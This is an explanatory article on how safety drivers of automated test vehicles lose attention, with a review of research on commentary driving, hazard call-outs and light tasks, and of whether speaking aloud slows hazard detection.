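# Commentary driving, hazard call-outs and light tasks for safety drivers of automated vehicles

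## What a safety driver does and why attention fails

A safety driver is a trained person who supervises an automated vehicle during testing and takes over the steering or braking when the system fails. Companies also call this person a vehicle operator, autonomous specialist or mission specialist. Most of the job is watching, and people watch badly when little happens for a long time. Some developers therefore require activities known as active engagement techniques, such as talking through the hazards ahead or answering an occasional quiz question. These add work to a job that already requires attention, so whether they help depends on why attention declines, and psychologists disagree about that.

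### The job

The safety driver sits in the driver's seat, hands on or close to the wheel and a foot near the brake, while the software steers, accelerates and brakes. A shift can last hours. The driver has to watch both the road and the system, because how much a pedestrian at the kerb matters depends mainly on what the vehicle is about to do. The software often does not detect its own errors, so it gives no warning of them. The driver then has to notice from the vehicle's movement that something is wrong, decide whether it is a fault or an odd but correct manoeuvre, and act in the time left.

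SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor it constantly. At Level 3, which some consumer cars offer, the car does the monitoring and alerts the driver when a takeover (resuming steering or braking) is necessary. A test vehicle may have software meant for Level 4, which needs no human fallback, but its safety driver must still monitor it constantly, as at Level 2.

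Much of the research on takeovers uses an alert, and a quick response to an alarm is weak evidence that the same person would have spotted the fault unaided. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews 20 articles on attention in partly automated driving, 18 of them based on simulators. In some of the experiments the automation failed silently or missed an obstacle, and in others it requested a takeover. The review also cites an analysis of a partly automated vehicle on real roads, in which the driver had to interact with the vehicle only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles per hour.

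### Safety drivers in 2026

Safety drivers have become a smaller part of automated driving in the United States, though they have not disappeared. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (2026), Sierra Espeland of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, analysed crashes in which an automated driving system had been active within the previous 30 seconds. Vehicles with no safety driver accounted for 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in the second half of 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025. This shift reflects the growth of driverless mileage and does not show whether vehicles are safer with or without a safety driver.

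Avride, which tests in Texas, still has an operator in the vehicle whenever its system drives on public roads. Some of its vehicles have carried paying passengers on Uber's platform in Dallas since December 2025. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's driving system after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with an operator in the driver's seat. One crash led to an alleged minor injury. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, investigators had watched video of each crash and seen vehicles change lanes into other cars, fail to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

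Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), reports 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. Avride wrote that operators had not prevented collisions because the vehicle could move sideways so abruptly that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Software updates between January and March restricted these movements. A later update added a collision warning for the operator, and 60% of the fleet had it by 8 August.

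The two federal documents show that a safety driver's presence did not prevent these crashes, but not where the operators were looking or how many tried to brake. The Autopian's *This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes with safety drivers* reported that Avride would not discuss whether human intervention could have stopped the crashes. The company's explanation is plausible for a sudden swerve, and if it is right, no engagement technique would have helped, since even a fully attentive person needs time to react. It fits less well with the crashes into stationary objects, which the recall does not cover. In those crashes, the operator would often have had the obstacle in view for longer, but may have expected the vehicle to stop and realised too late that it would not.

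### Ways in which attention fails

The best-documented problem is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events as time spent monitoring grows. Norman Mackworth described it in the 1940s in his research on radar operators. According to McWilliams and Ward, most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes of a task, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. In *Designing for human attention*, the psychologists Sharpe and Tyndall say that experience helps but does not remove the limit, and they point to research on elite military personnel who could not stay highly vigilant indefinitely, even after intensive training.

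Underload is a level of demand so low that performance suffers. Mark Young, a professor of human factors and former rail accident inspector, has spent much of his career studying underload and thinks people often misunderstand it. It differs from idleness because the supervisor of an automated vehicle still has an essential task, but it demands very little. It also differs from boredom, which is a feeling, and from the ease of a practised skill. *Staying in Control* (Young, 2024) explains that an experienced motorist on a familiar road gives driving little thought but can still respond fast, whereas an underloaded person responds more slowly.

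Monotonous, undemanding work also produces passive fatigue, a mixture of tiredness and disengagement. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, distinguish it from active fatigue, which follows sustained mental effort, and from fatigue caused by lost sleep. Mind-wandering often accompanies passive fatigue. In a simulator study by Körber and colleagues that Chong and Baldwin describe, people supervising an automated car reported more mind-wandering towards the end of the drive, and their pupils shrank steadily, a rough sign of falling alertness.

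Overreliance is more a matter of belief. A safety driver who has seen the vehicle handle the same junction 200 times may reasonably conclude that it needs less checking, which Young calls a natural response to a reliable system. The driver can still pay attention but no longer sees the need, and a quiz question does not correct a mistaken belief about the software. Underload and overreliance can occur together. Young presents the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, as a case of underload, but the safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme, which would fit overreliance just as well.

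Sleepiness and distraction are separate problems, since a driver can be wide awake and still miss a cyclist while planning dinner. Monotonous monitoring makes people prone to both, which is probably why the two are confused. The main causes of sleepiness are lost sleep and the time of day, and researchers often measure it with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a self-rating from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). If a fleet introduces a talking task and finds its safety drivers less sleepy, that result is useful, but it doesn't show that they detect hazards sooner.

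### How large the decline is

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, reports the measurement closest to a safety driver's task. Participants sat in a simulated automated vehicle for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation would miss, with no alarm to help them. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and their reactions slowed. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful. The sample was small, at 22 people according to McWilliams and Ward's table of studies, but each person was compared with themselves.

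Evidence from real roads is consistent with this but less direct. McWilliams and Ward describe a 60-minute highway experiment in which 22 drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a small vibration. They responded more slowly with the automation on than when driving themselves, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. The slower responses show that spare attention declined, but not that anyone missed a hazard. The button task itself may also have kept the drivers more alert than they would have been without it.

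A larger simulator experiment in the same review, with 168 people, staged an emergency in which a parked van pulled out in front of the car after 10 or 30 minutes. People who had been supervising reacted later than people who had been driving. Two other studies, which asked participants to look out for particular billboards or for red cars, had weaker results. Response times did not change significantly over the drive, but both studies found signs of declining vigilance on other measures, so whether a study finds a decline depends partly on what the researchers measure.

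In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2023), Figalová, Bieg and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 23 people during three 17-minute rides in a prototype automated car on a German test track. In one ride, participants drove. In another, they supervised constantly and had to intervene if the system failed, as a safety driver does. In the third, the car would alert them in advance if they had to take over.

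Participants rated their mental workload about 14 points lower and their sleepiness 0.8 points higher on the Karolinska scale when waiting for an alert than when driving manually. Constant supervision did not differ significantly from manual driving on either measure, and the brain recordings followed the same pattern. The clearest signs of underload therefore appeared when participants waited for an alert, which is not a safety driver's role. However, seventeen minutes on an empty loop is much shorter than a shift, and all the participants were new to automated vehicles, so someone in their third month on the job might well respond differently. The researchers also did not test whether participants detected hazards.

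### Two theories and their opposite advice

Young and his colleague Neville Stanton proposed an explanation of underload in 2002. Older models treat attentional capacity as fixed, so performance suffers only when a task demands too much, and an easy task should never be a problem. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton use malleable attentional resources theory to argue that capacity shrinks when mental workload falls. Someone supervising would then be unable to manage an emergency that they could have managed while driving.

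Young's evidence comes from giving people in a driving simulator a side task, such as judging whether two rotated figures are the same, and tracking their eyes. If capacity were fixed, people should give about as many answers per second of looking at the side task under automation as in manual driving. Fewer answers per second imply that capacity has shrunk. Young reports that it typically shrinks within the first minute of low demand, and that full re-engagement can take up to a minute. Vigilance usually declines much more slowly, over 15 minutes, so the theory may describe a different process from the one Mackworth found, or only the beginning of it.

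According to the rival view, resource theory, monitoring is hard work because staying ready for a rare event uses up limited mental resources faster than the brain can restore them. Grier and colleagues (2003) contrast this with the traditional view that monitoring is tedious but undemanding, and that performance declines because people are under-aroused. The high workload and stress ratings in Greenlee and colleagues' study fit resource theory better than underload.

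The same group then tested the idea more directly, in an experiment that Rice University announced in *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Sixty people supervised a simulated car for 40 minutes in fog. The car passed vehicles waiting at intersections, and participants had to press a button if one stuck out about 38 centimetres into their lane. Each vehicle was visible for about a third of a second. Half the participants saw one every two seconds, and the rest saw one every four. The researchers also varied whether participants could predict which side of the road a vehicle would appear on.

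Participants detected fewer hazards when vehicles came faster or appeared on an unpredictable side. If underload were the cause of missed hazards, these busier conditions should have improved detection. Detection also declined over time, mainly after the first ten minutes. Some of that decline came from participants' growing reluctance to press the button, perhaps because hazards had been more frequent in the practice drive. But they also became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones.

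This is good evidence that monitoring can overload people, but weaker evidence that overload causes the decline over time. Resource theory implies a steeper decline under heavier demand. On average, detection did fall more in the most demanding condition (20%) than in the least demanding one (6%), but the difference was not statistically significant, possibly because each condition had only 15 people. The task itself may also have created the overload, because it required fifteen to thirty split-second judgements a minute, whereas a safety driver on a quiet suburban test route might go several minutes without a close call. McWilliams and Ward note that people usually report lower workload after automated driving than after manual driving, and most of the studies they cover did not set such a relentless task.

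The two theories lead to opposite advice on whether to give safety drivers an extra task. If capacity shrinks when demand is low, a moderate extra task should prevent this and leave the driver better prepared for a failure. If monitoring drains a limited supply of attention, an extra task drains it sooner, and the sensible remedies are breaks, shorter shifts and easier monitoring. The fog experiment does not settle the question because it increased the amount of monitoring rather than adding a second task.

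Sharpe and Tyndall favour a third account, in which people gradually lose control of their attention and their minds drift. This would explain why a short break restores performance so quickly. A task that keeps returning a person's thoughts to the road might also help, though that is an inference from the theory and not a finding.

Even supporters of the underload explanation do not expect every task to help. Young wants added activities to be related to driving and suggests a running verbal commentary as an example. The four techniques in use or under discussion differ a good deal on this point:

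- **Commentary driving** means saying aloud, continuously, what one sees, what might happen and what one will do about it. A safety driver might say, "Delivery van stopped on the right, someone could step out from behind it, I'm covering the brake."
- A **hazard call-out** is a short phrase given only when a hazard or a defined event appears, for example "Cyclist, right."
- **Action prediction** means stating in advance what the vehicle should do next: "It should slow for that bus and stay in this lane." If the vehicle then starts to pull out, the departure from the prediction is easier to notice.
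- A **light task** is a brief activity with little or no connection to driving. Waymo, which calls its version an interactive cognitive task, has suggested having operators push a button on the steering wheel during long inactive periods, as Axios reported in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*.

Waymo's button press also helps check the operator's alertness, since a late or missing response can be a sign that it is declining. Whichever theory is right, a fleet could use the button to decide when to send a safety driver on a break, even if pressing it did nothing to keep that person's attention on the road.

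## How to give a driving commentary, and what training in it achieves

Commentary driving, which Mark Young suggests as a remedy for underload, is older than automated vehicles. British police forces use it to train drivers for emergency calls and pursuits, and advanced motoring groups teach it to the public. Nearly all the research on it concerns people who were driving manually or watching films of a road. Safety drivers do a different job, and some of the method does not apply to them.

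### How the police teach it

The reasoning behind the method appears in the Home Office's *Roadcraft* (1974), a later printing of a police drivers' manual from 1960. It tells drivers to base their plans on what they can see, what they cannot see and what may reasonably develop. If passengers are gathering on the platform of a bus and there is a stop ahead, for instance, the bus is probably about to pull in. The same three questions still turn up in advice to ordinary motorists, such as North Lincolnshire Council's *How good are your observations and planning?*

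A spoken commentary lets an instructor hear this reasoning. Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017), in *Commentary driver training*, cite two police texts from 1997 for the technique, Coyne's edition of *Roadcraft* and Sharp's *Human Aspects of Police Driving*. (This is Angela Young, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, not Mark Young.)

The most detailed description of how commentary is taught comes from TRL, a British transport research organisation, which interviewed two police driving instructors in February 2008. Police drivers take a basic course without commentary, then are introduced to it in the second week of the four-week course that follows. They begin by describing the car's start-up procedure and the weather. Later they add the direction of the road, then junctions, until they can keep up a full commentary. Each trainee practises for about 40 minutes a day for two weeks.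 Three trainees share a car and take turns driving, so each spends about twice as long listening to the others. Assuming ten working days, each trainee speaks for nearly seven hours and listens for over thirteen.

Some forces link the commentary to the "system of car control", a sequence that drivers work through at every hazard. The instructors listed its headings as information, position, speed, gear and acceleration, so a trainee says what the hazard is, then where to place the car, how fast to approach, which gear to use and when to accelerate away.

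### What to say, and how far ahead to look

Civilian advanced drivers learn much the same thing. In *silent commentary* (2020), published by the British advanced driving organisation IAM RoadSmart, a member recalls that the commentary in its Masters test had to be constant and of a high standard throughout. IAM RoadSmart and the College of Policing both sat on the advisory board of Roadcraft in 2020.

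*Spoken Thoughts* (Sutton, 2018), a guide for members of the same organisation, ranks what a driver should mention. Anything likely to affect safety comes first, including junctions, blind corners, parked cars that block the view and vehicles that may change lanes. Mirror checks, signals, road surface and changes of speed come next. Clues to something further off come last, such as bins on the pavement, which suggest a refuse lorry round the corner. Sutton puts pedestrians and cyclists in the second group, but for a test vehicle they clearly belong in the first.

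Drivers should start with the furthest point they can see and describe the road back towards the car. Some police forces teach this as "far, medium, near". Farnworth, in *Driving Tips from the St. Helens Group*, uses far distance, middle distance and behind, so the driver mentions a roundabout or the crest of a hill first, then the parked cars, and then checks the mirror. How far ahead drivers look depends on their speed. At 60 miles per hour a car covers 88 feet a second, and the Home Office manual notes that the driver's eyes settle a long way ahead while the foreground blurs. In slow traffic drivers look less far ahead and can see small details.

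Smart Driving's *Commentary structure* suggests giving an observation, an assessment and a plan for each hazard. For example, "the road bends to the right" is an observation, "it looks tight and I can't see round it" is an assessment, and the speed the driver then chooses is the plan. Beginners tend to stop at the observation. Farnworth's example is "traffic lights ahead", which leaves out what the driver will do.

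Drivers should speak before they begin a manoeuvre, because someone who says "slowing for the bus" after braking has not shown when they noticed the bus. Drivers should also break off when something more urgent appears. Smart Driving tells them to stop mid-sentence and change the subject, and Sutton points out that when a tractor pulls out of a farm gate, stopping the car matters more than describing the tractor.

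### How an instructor corrects it

An instructor listening to a commentary can check whether the driver looks far enough ahead, speaks early enough and mentions the most dangerous thing first. Sutton gives the example of a driver who introduces a built-up area in polished terms but fails to mention the school crossing patrol stepping into the road. Police instructors sometimes correct an omission by asking a question that draws the trainee's attention to part of the scene without giving the answer.

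Omissions are harder to interpret. TRL describes a driver who slows near a parked lorry after glimpsing a pedestrian's legs beneath it. If the instructor asks what about the lorry made him slow down, he may answer "nothing", and the instructor may wrongly conclude that he saw no hazard. "What made you slow down there?" is a better question. People also say less when they are busy. In a 1986 experiment by Hughes and Cole that TRL reviews, people watching a film of a route mentioned vehicles 76% more than people driving it. A driver who says little at a difficult junction may therefore just be attending to it.

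The technique does not suit everyone. The police instructors thought trainees needed to be able to do two things at once and not be shy. TRL adds that people with weaker language skills could be at a disadvantage. A fleet that scores its safety drivers on commentary could end up measuring how fluently they speak.

### A sample, and the same street for a safety driver

A manual driver on a wet British high street might say the following, which takes a little under 30 seconds at a brisk pace:

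> "Thirty limit, road's wet. Lights ahead have been green for a while, so I expect them to change. Bus at the stop before them, passengers getting off. Somebody may cross in front of it where I can't see. Mirror, car behind, well back. Easing off, moving out to give the bus room, brake covered. Woman at the front of the bus has seen me and is waiting. Clear of the bus. Lights now amber. Mirror, braking gently to stop."

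A safety driver in an automated vehicle on the same street might say:

> "Thirty limit, road's wet. Lights ahead have been green for a while, so the car should be ready to stop. Bus at its stop before the lights, passengers getting off. The car should slow and move out. Mirror, nobody close behind. Not slowing yet. Foot over the brake. If we're still at thirty by that lamp post, I brake. Slowing now, moving out. Woman in front of the bus, waiting. Clear. Lights amber, the car should brake. It's braking."

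The hazards are the same, but the plan has changed. "Easing off" described what the manual driver was about to do, whereas "the car should slow" is an expectation about software and may be wrong. The safety driver therefore also needs a point at which to stop waiting, which here is the lamp post. Without one, it is easy to keep giving the vehicle another second, which may be what happened in some of Avride's crashes into stationary objects.

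The safety driver still checks the mirror, because a sudden takeover is itself risky when a car is close behind. The driver leaves gears and routine signals out of the commentary.

A more awkward difference is that a safety driver cannot slow the car without taking over from the system. Sutton warns beginners that talking may make them slow down, and the police instructors told TRL that it can slow even advanced drivers. This helps a manual driver, because a slower car leaves more time to see and to speak. The sentence about the lamp post takes roughly four seconds to say, and at 30 miles per hour the car travels about 50 metres in that time, so the safety driver has to say it early or leave it out.

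A safety driver can also slip into describing what the vehicle is doing. "Slowing for the bus, moving out, straightening up" sounds attentive, but a driver could say it from feeling the car move, without looking far down the road. This is harder to do when driving manually, because the car does nothing until the driver decides. A fleet supervisor should listen for whether the driver mentions the bus before the car reacts to it.

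Police training has started to cover assisted driving, and the newest Roadcraft handbooks describe common driver-assistance features, according to Police Professional's *Latest handbooks set ‘gold standard’ in police driver and rider training*. But none of the experiments below tested a commentary like the second sample.

### Whether training improves hazard perception

Most of the evidence comes from hazard perception tests, in which people watch road videos and respond as soon as they see a hazard developing. Scores correlate with drivers' collision risk, so researchers consider the scores worth improving.

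Crundall, Andrews and colleagues (2010), in *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator*, came closer to real driving. They assessed learner drivers on a simulated route with nine hazards, trained one group in commentary driving, and then compared its driving with an untrained group's. The trained learners had fewer crashes and both slowed and braked sooner. The untrained learners approached hazards as if surprised by them. Training helped more with some types of hazard than others. It is encouraging that training improved the learners' driving, but learners have more room to improve than professional safety drivers.

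*Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers* (Isler, Starkey and Williamson, 2009) reports an experiment with 24 New Zealanders aged 18 or 19. Participants watched a road video, and whenever they saw an immediate hazard they clicked a mouse and briefly named it. At the same time, they used the mouse to keep a moving dot inside a square, as a substitute for steering. Eight participants then practised giving a running commentary on 12 more videos. Another eight watched those videos without speaking, and the remaining eight watched muted television commercials.

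In the second test, the trained group found 77% of the hazards and the untrained group 63%. The groups did not differ in tracking errors. The gap arose mainly because the untrained group's score fell from 76%, while the trained group's rose only slightly, from 73%. The researchers concluded that the second set of videos was harder, since the scores of eight experienced drivers who took the same training fell from 88% to 75%. That is probably right, but there was no untrained group of experienced drivers, so it remains possible that commentary made them worse. The result for speed is even less certain, because the paper gives the trained group's average response time as 6.83 seconds in one place and 7.66 in another, and the untrained group's as 7.65.

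Isler and colleagues think their young drivers more likely missed hazards at first because they chose to concentrate on the dot than because tracking it had used up their attention. The computer beeped whenever they lost the dot. The researchers think commentary then made the drivers more aware of how much the hazards mattered. They also cite a 2007 experiment by Wallis and Horswill in which commentary training made young drivers more willing to call a situation hazardous. A safety driver with that willingness would probably take over earlier, but also make more unnecessary takeovers.

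A later study from the same laboratory found a bigger difference. In *The effects of road commentary training on novice drivers' visual search behaviour*, Cantwell, Isler and Starkey (2013) split 20 learners, with an average age under 17, into two groups of ten. One group practised commentary and then identified 85% of hazards, while the group that had only watched the videos identified 64%. The trained learners also looked at more areas of the scene, often places where hazards were likely, such as rows of parked cars, but they looked at the mirrors no more than before.

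People can apparently benefit from commentary without speaking. McKenna, Horswill and Alexander (2006) found that drivers' hazard perception improved after they listened to an expert's commentary on a video, without giving their own. According to Isler and colleagues, the same researchers found that people trained to anticipate hazards also took fewer risks in video tests of speed, following distance and overtaking. Young and colleagues cite gains from listening to commentary for as little as eight minutes. They also cite gains among experienced police drivers and among people who had held a licence for an average of over 50 years. Wetton, Hill and Horswill (2013) asked some listeners to then practise commentary silently, which brought no further gain, although nobody could check that they had done it.

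Most of these studies tested people after they had stopped commentating. Isler's participants named each hazard during the test but gave no running commentary, Cantwell's only clicked, and McKenna's had never given a commentary. The studies therefore support training in commentary more than they support giving a commentary on the job.

### The placebo objection

In many of the video studies, the comparison group watched the same film without sound and had no task. They may have paid little attention and expected no benefit, while the people who heard an expert knew they were being trained. Part of the apparent effect of commentary could come from expecting to improve, or simply from having a reason to look for hazards.

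Young and colleagues designed their 2017 experiment to deal with this. Forty-six licensed drivers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, watched a 30-minute road video and pressed a key whenever they saw a hazard. Half of them heard an expert commentary with the video. The researchers told the half without commentary that the video was training in safe driving, so that both groups would expect to improve. Everyone then took three hazard perception tests of about seven minutes each. Half of each group spoke a commentary during the first two tests, and nobody did in the third.

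Among participants who stayed silent throughout, those who had heard the expert commentary identified more hazards in the first of three tests than those who had not, but this advantage was gone by the second. They did not respond faster in any of the tests. Participants who had practised speaking did no better in the final silent test than those who had not. While speaking, participants who had heard the expert responded about 0.4 seconds later than silent participants, and a block of practice did not remove the delay.

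This is the best-controlled of the video experiments, and it weakens the case for commentary as a special kind of training. Actively searching for hazards seems to have worked just as well. But the experiment was too small to reliably detect anything except a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Most participants had also been driving for a year or more, and nobody corrected their commentary. Half an hour of video is weaker training than a police trainee's two weeks with an instructor in the next seat.

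There is some evidence that broader courses produce longer-lasting change. Chapman, Underwood and Roberts (2002) combined commentary with practice in anticipating hazards and searching the road. Isler and colleagues report that some of the resulting differences in eye movements were still measurable in the laboratory three to six months later. Because the course included three kinds of training, it is hard to attribute these differences to any one of them.

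### Whether it prevents crashes

No published study appears to compare the crash records of police drivers trained with and without commentary. The technique's long use shows that instructors value it and is a reason to take it seriously, but it does not show how much effect the training has.

The nearest evidence concerns police driver training as a whole. *The Effects of Driver Training on Simulated Driving Performance* (Dorn and Barker, 2005) compared 54 police-trained drivers with 56 others on a simulated route. When overtaking a slow bus, the others were more than three times as likely to pull onto the wrong side of the road where it was dangerous. Police drivers also slowed down more as they approached a parked bus with passengers getting off, although their speed when passing it was not significantly lower. The study did not use crashes as an outcome. It also cannot isolate the effect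 of commentary, because the police courses covered much more than that and the police drivers were more than twice as likely to have driven over 15,000 miles in the past year.

The only crash result for learners is mixed. Gregersen (1994) followed learners for two years after training that included commentary. TRL reports that they had more accidents than untrained drivers in the first year and fewer in the second. Gregersen's explanation was that new drivers were too busy controlling the car to use what they had learned. TRL advised against live commentary for learners and preferred questions after the event. However, New Zealand's full licence test includes a commentary, and the country's official learner site, Drive, recommends teaching the technique once a learner is reasonably comfortable behind the wheel. Safety drivers are usually past that stage, but in their first week with an automated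 system they may be as preoccupied with it as a learner is with controlling the car.

### Building a skill and sustaining attention

Studies of commentary training mostly measure what a person can do after a course. They hardly test whether that person is still watching two hours into a quiet shift, so they don't establish that safety drivers should talk while they supervise. Isler's test clips lasted between 15 and 78 seconds, with a break after each. Young and colleagues' tests took about seven minutes each, too short to show the full vigilance decrement.

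Lack of skill is also unlikely to cause the decrement, since the people in Greenlee's simulator who missed more hazards as the drive went on had presumably not forgotten what a hazard looked like. Better anticipation might reduce such a decline, because a driver who expects someone to step out from behind a bus knows where to look, but it would do little for a driver whose mind had wandered before the bus came into view. Speaking aloud might restore a driver's attention even if it taught the driver nothing, but showing this would take long supervised drives with and without commentary.

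A fleet operator can act on the first claim without accepting the second. It could have new safety drivers commentate for a couple of weeks with an instructor beside them, use the commentary to find out which hazards they overlook, and then let them supervise in silence. Button-press practice on videos from the operator's own routes might bring some of the same benefits for less money. Making drivers commentate throughout every shift goes further, and the training experiments do not justify it.

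## Whether speaking aloud slows the detection of hazards

A safety driver who commentates for a whole shift has to describe one thing while looking for the next. That may carry a dual-task cost, the loss in speed or accuracy on one task caused by doing another at the same time, as when a driver talks on the phone. Commentary might be different because the driver is talking about the road. Psychologists at Nottingham's two universities have tested this in two papers. They found a cost, but the later paper suggests that it affects only some speakers, and the reason is unclear.

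### Speaking compared with silence

*Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses* (Young, Chapman and Crundall, 2014) reports two experiments based on hazard perception tests. In the first, people who gave a live commentary took significantly longer to respond to hazards than a silent control group. In the second, the researchers introduced a shorter, clipped commentary to try to make the task easier. People responded later and less accurately with either kind of commentary than in silence, and the researchers found no difference between the two kinds.

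The obvious way for a fleet to make commentary less distracting is to have drivers say less. Finding no difference between clipped and fuller commentary is evidence against this remedy, but it does not prove that the two are equally distracting. The result also may not apply to hazard call-outs, because a driver who gives only those is silent most of the time.

In the first experiment, the groups differed in more than whether they spoke. The speakers had watched a video with an expert's commentary beforehand, and the silent group had not heard one. Hearing an expert usually helps people find hazards, so speaking was the more likely cause of the speakers' poorer performance. But ordinary talk about the road may be harmless, and the problem may come from trying to talk like an expert.

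### Four groups and three tests

Young and colleagues also designed their 2017 experiment, which cast doubt on commentary as a special kind of training, to separate these possibilities. They randomly divided 48 people into four groups and later excluded two people who had not followed the instructions. The remaining 46 had an average age of 20.

| Group | People | 30-minute road video | Tests 1 and 2 | Test 3 |
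|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, silent | 11 | With expert commentary | Silent | Silent |
| Trained, speaking | 11 | With expert commentary | Live commentary | Silent |
| Untrained, silent | 12 | Muted | Silent | Silent |
| Untrained, speaking | 12 | Muted | Live commentary | Silent |

"Trained" means only that a person had listened to the expert's commentary for half an hour. The researchers told the trained speakers to use that commentary as a guide for their own. They gave the untrained speakers only a brief description of a commentary and told them to keep talking throughout each clip. Each test contained ten hazards, and everyone responded to them by pressing a key.

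In the first two tests, trained speakers identified significantly fewer hazards than untrained speakers and responded later. The video that had briefly helped the silent group apparently worsened the speakers' performance. In the third test, when everyone was silent, the groups no longer differed, so the harm came from speaking during the test and did not last.

The untrained speakers showed no such loss, and Young and colleagues conclude that what they call a naive commentary does not impair hazard perception. In their abstract, however, they write that producing a live commentary is detrimental "even after practice", without adding that this applied only to people who had first heard an expert. The practice also amounted to only about seven minutes.

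The paper also doesn't show that untrained talk is safe. It gives no direct statistical comparison between the untrained speakers and the untrained silent group, and each group had only 12 people. A simple comparison of two groups that small would miss even a large effect about half the time.

### What the 0.4 seconds means

The trained speakers' delay was about 0.4 seconds, in which a car travels just over 5 metres at 30 miles per hour and nearly 11 at 60, enough to determine whether some collisions happen. But the figure also reflects missed hazards, because the researchers recorded each miss as the longest response time that would still have counted as correct. This prevents a person who responded only to the easiest hazards from looking quick, but it automatically makes a group that misses more hazards look slower.

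If the longest permitted time was four seconds more than a typical response, one extra miss in every ten hazards would add 0.4 seconds to the average, even with key presses as fast as before. The trained speakers clearly did worse, but they may have responded a little late to many hazards or missed a few entirely, which are very different failures for a safety driver.

The scoring rules create another uncertainty. The researchers counted a response as incorrect if someone pressed the key far too often during a clip, typically 5 to 20 times when there was only one hazard. Two trained speakers did this so often that they were left out of the accuracy and response-time results, which reduced that group to nine.

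Expert commentators mention many things that never become dangerous, so some trained participants who spoke aloud may have started responding to every parked car and side road. Part of their apparent failure to detect hazards would then be over-reporting. This would fit Wallis and Horswill's finding that commentary training makes young drivers more willing to call a situation hazardous. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because trained participants who stayed silent did well in the first test. The distinction matters to fleet operators because drivers who miss hazards need different help from those who report too many.

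### What the eye movements show

In both papers, the researchers also recorded where people looked. Speakers made shorter fixations, the brief pauses on one spot when the eye takes in most of its detail. In 2014, Young and colleagues took this as a sign that commentary encourages people to examine the scene more actively. This was a hopeful but reasonable interpretation, since experienced drivers also make shorter fixations than novices.

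The later experiment makes it less convincing that training taught people to search better. Both speaking groups made shorter and more frequent fixations, whether or not they had heard the expert, and the difference disappeared in the third test, when they stopped talking. If training had improved their search, the trained group should have kept making such fixations while silent. Young and colleagues now attribute the short fixations to the effort of speaking. Earlier researchers had also seen short fixations during ordinary conversation.

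Speakers' first look at the hazard was also shorter. In the second test, it lasted 334 milliseconds on average for untrained speakers and 434 for untrained people who stayed silent. Among trained people, the figures were 355 and 407. Shorter looks may not explain why speakers missed hazards, because the untrained speakers had the shortest looks but did better than the trained speakers.

Savage and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an experiment on distracted drivers. Distraction changed drivers' eye movements and brain activity before a hazard appeared, but not how many hazards they detected. A fleet that tracks its drivers' eyes could therefore treat shorter fixations as a possible sign of mental load, but not as proof of missed hazards, let alone of better scanning.

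The results on how soon people looked at the hazard are mixed. In the 2014 study, speaking made no difference. It also made no difference in the first test of the 2017 study, but in the second test, people who spoke looked later than those who stayed silent. In the third test, people who had previously spoken looked sooner than those who had been silent all along. Young and colleagues could not easily explain this and suggest that fatigue and the change of task may have contributed.

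These averages are also very noisy. In the second test, untrained speakers first looked at the hazard about 2.3 seconds after it began to develop and trained speakers after about 0.9 seconds, yet the trained speakers responded later. Speaking did not significantly change how long people looked at hazards in total or how widely they searched from side to side. Most of the trained speakers' trouble therefore probably arose after they had first looked at the hazard.

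### Between seeing and responding

A driver can look at a cyclist without deciding that the cyclist is a danger. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, several studies have found that novice drivers look at a hazard as soon as experienced drivers do but take longer to respond. People also respond faster to hazards that they rate as riskier. Commentary could interfere with this judgement of risk, because a driver who is still finishing a sentence about a junction may look straight at the cyclist without yet having considered what the cyclist might do.

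Much of the distraction of speaking seems to come from planning what to say and starting to say it. In *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance*, Rann and Almor (2022) had students use a steering wheel to keep a marker lined up with a moving target. About every 20 seconds, a recorded voice gave a name, a job and an employer, and in some conditions the student had to greet the person and repeat the details. Tracking got worse as students prepared their reply and began to speak, then recovered while they were still speaking.

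This might explain why the clipped commentary did not help. A driver who says "bus, passengers, covering brake" uses fewer words but still has to choose what to mention and when. This is an inference, because Rann and Almor measured steering, not hazard detection, and their students were repeating information they had just heard. A commentator also has to decide what to say next before finishing the last phrase, so the planning hardly ever stops.

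Speaking also seems to interfere more than listening does. *Situational judgement in driver training and assessment* (Helman, 2008), the TRL review that drew on the police instructors, describes a simulator experiment by Lee, Lee and Boyle. Drivers paid less attention to pedestrians in potentially dangerous positions while answering questions about information they had heard, but not while listening to it.

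The delay may also come from the key press. A speaker who spots a child at the kerb has to say so and press the key, and may speak first. Young and colleagues did not analyse what their speakers said, so nobody knows how often they named a hazard before pressing. If they often did, they detected those hazards in good time and only the key presses were late. That would reassure fleet operators only a little, because braking is also a manual response and speaking could delay it in the same way.

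### Descriptions that did no harm

At least one experiment has found no harm from talking about the road. In 1997 Crundall and Underwood had licensed drivers describe what they were looking at during a hazard perception test. Some reported naturally, while others used only one or two words and mentioned only what they were attending to at that moment. Hazard perception and fixation length did not differ between the conditions.

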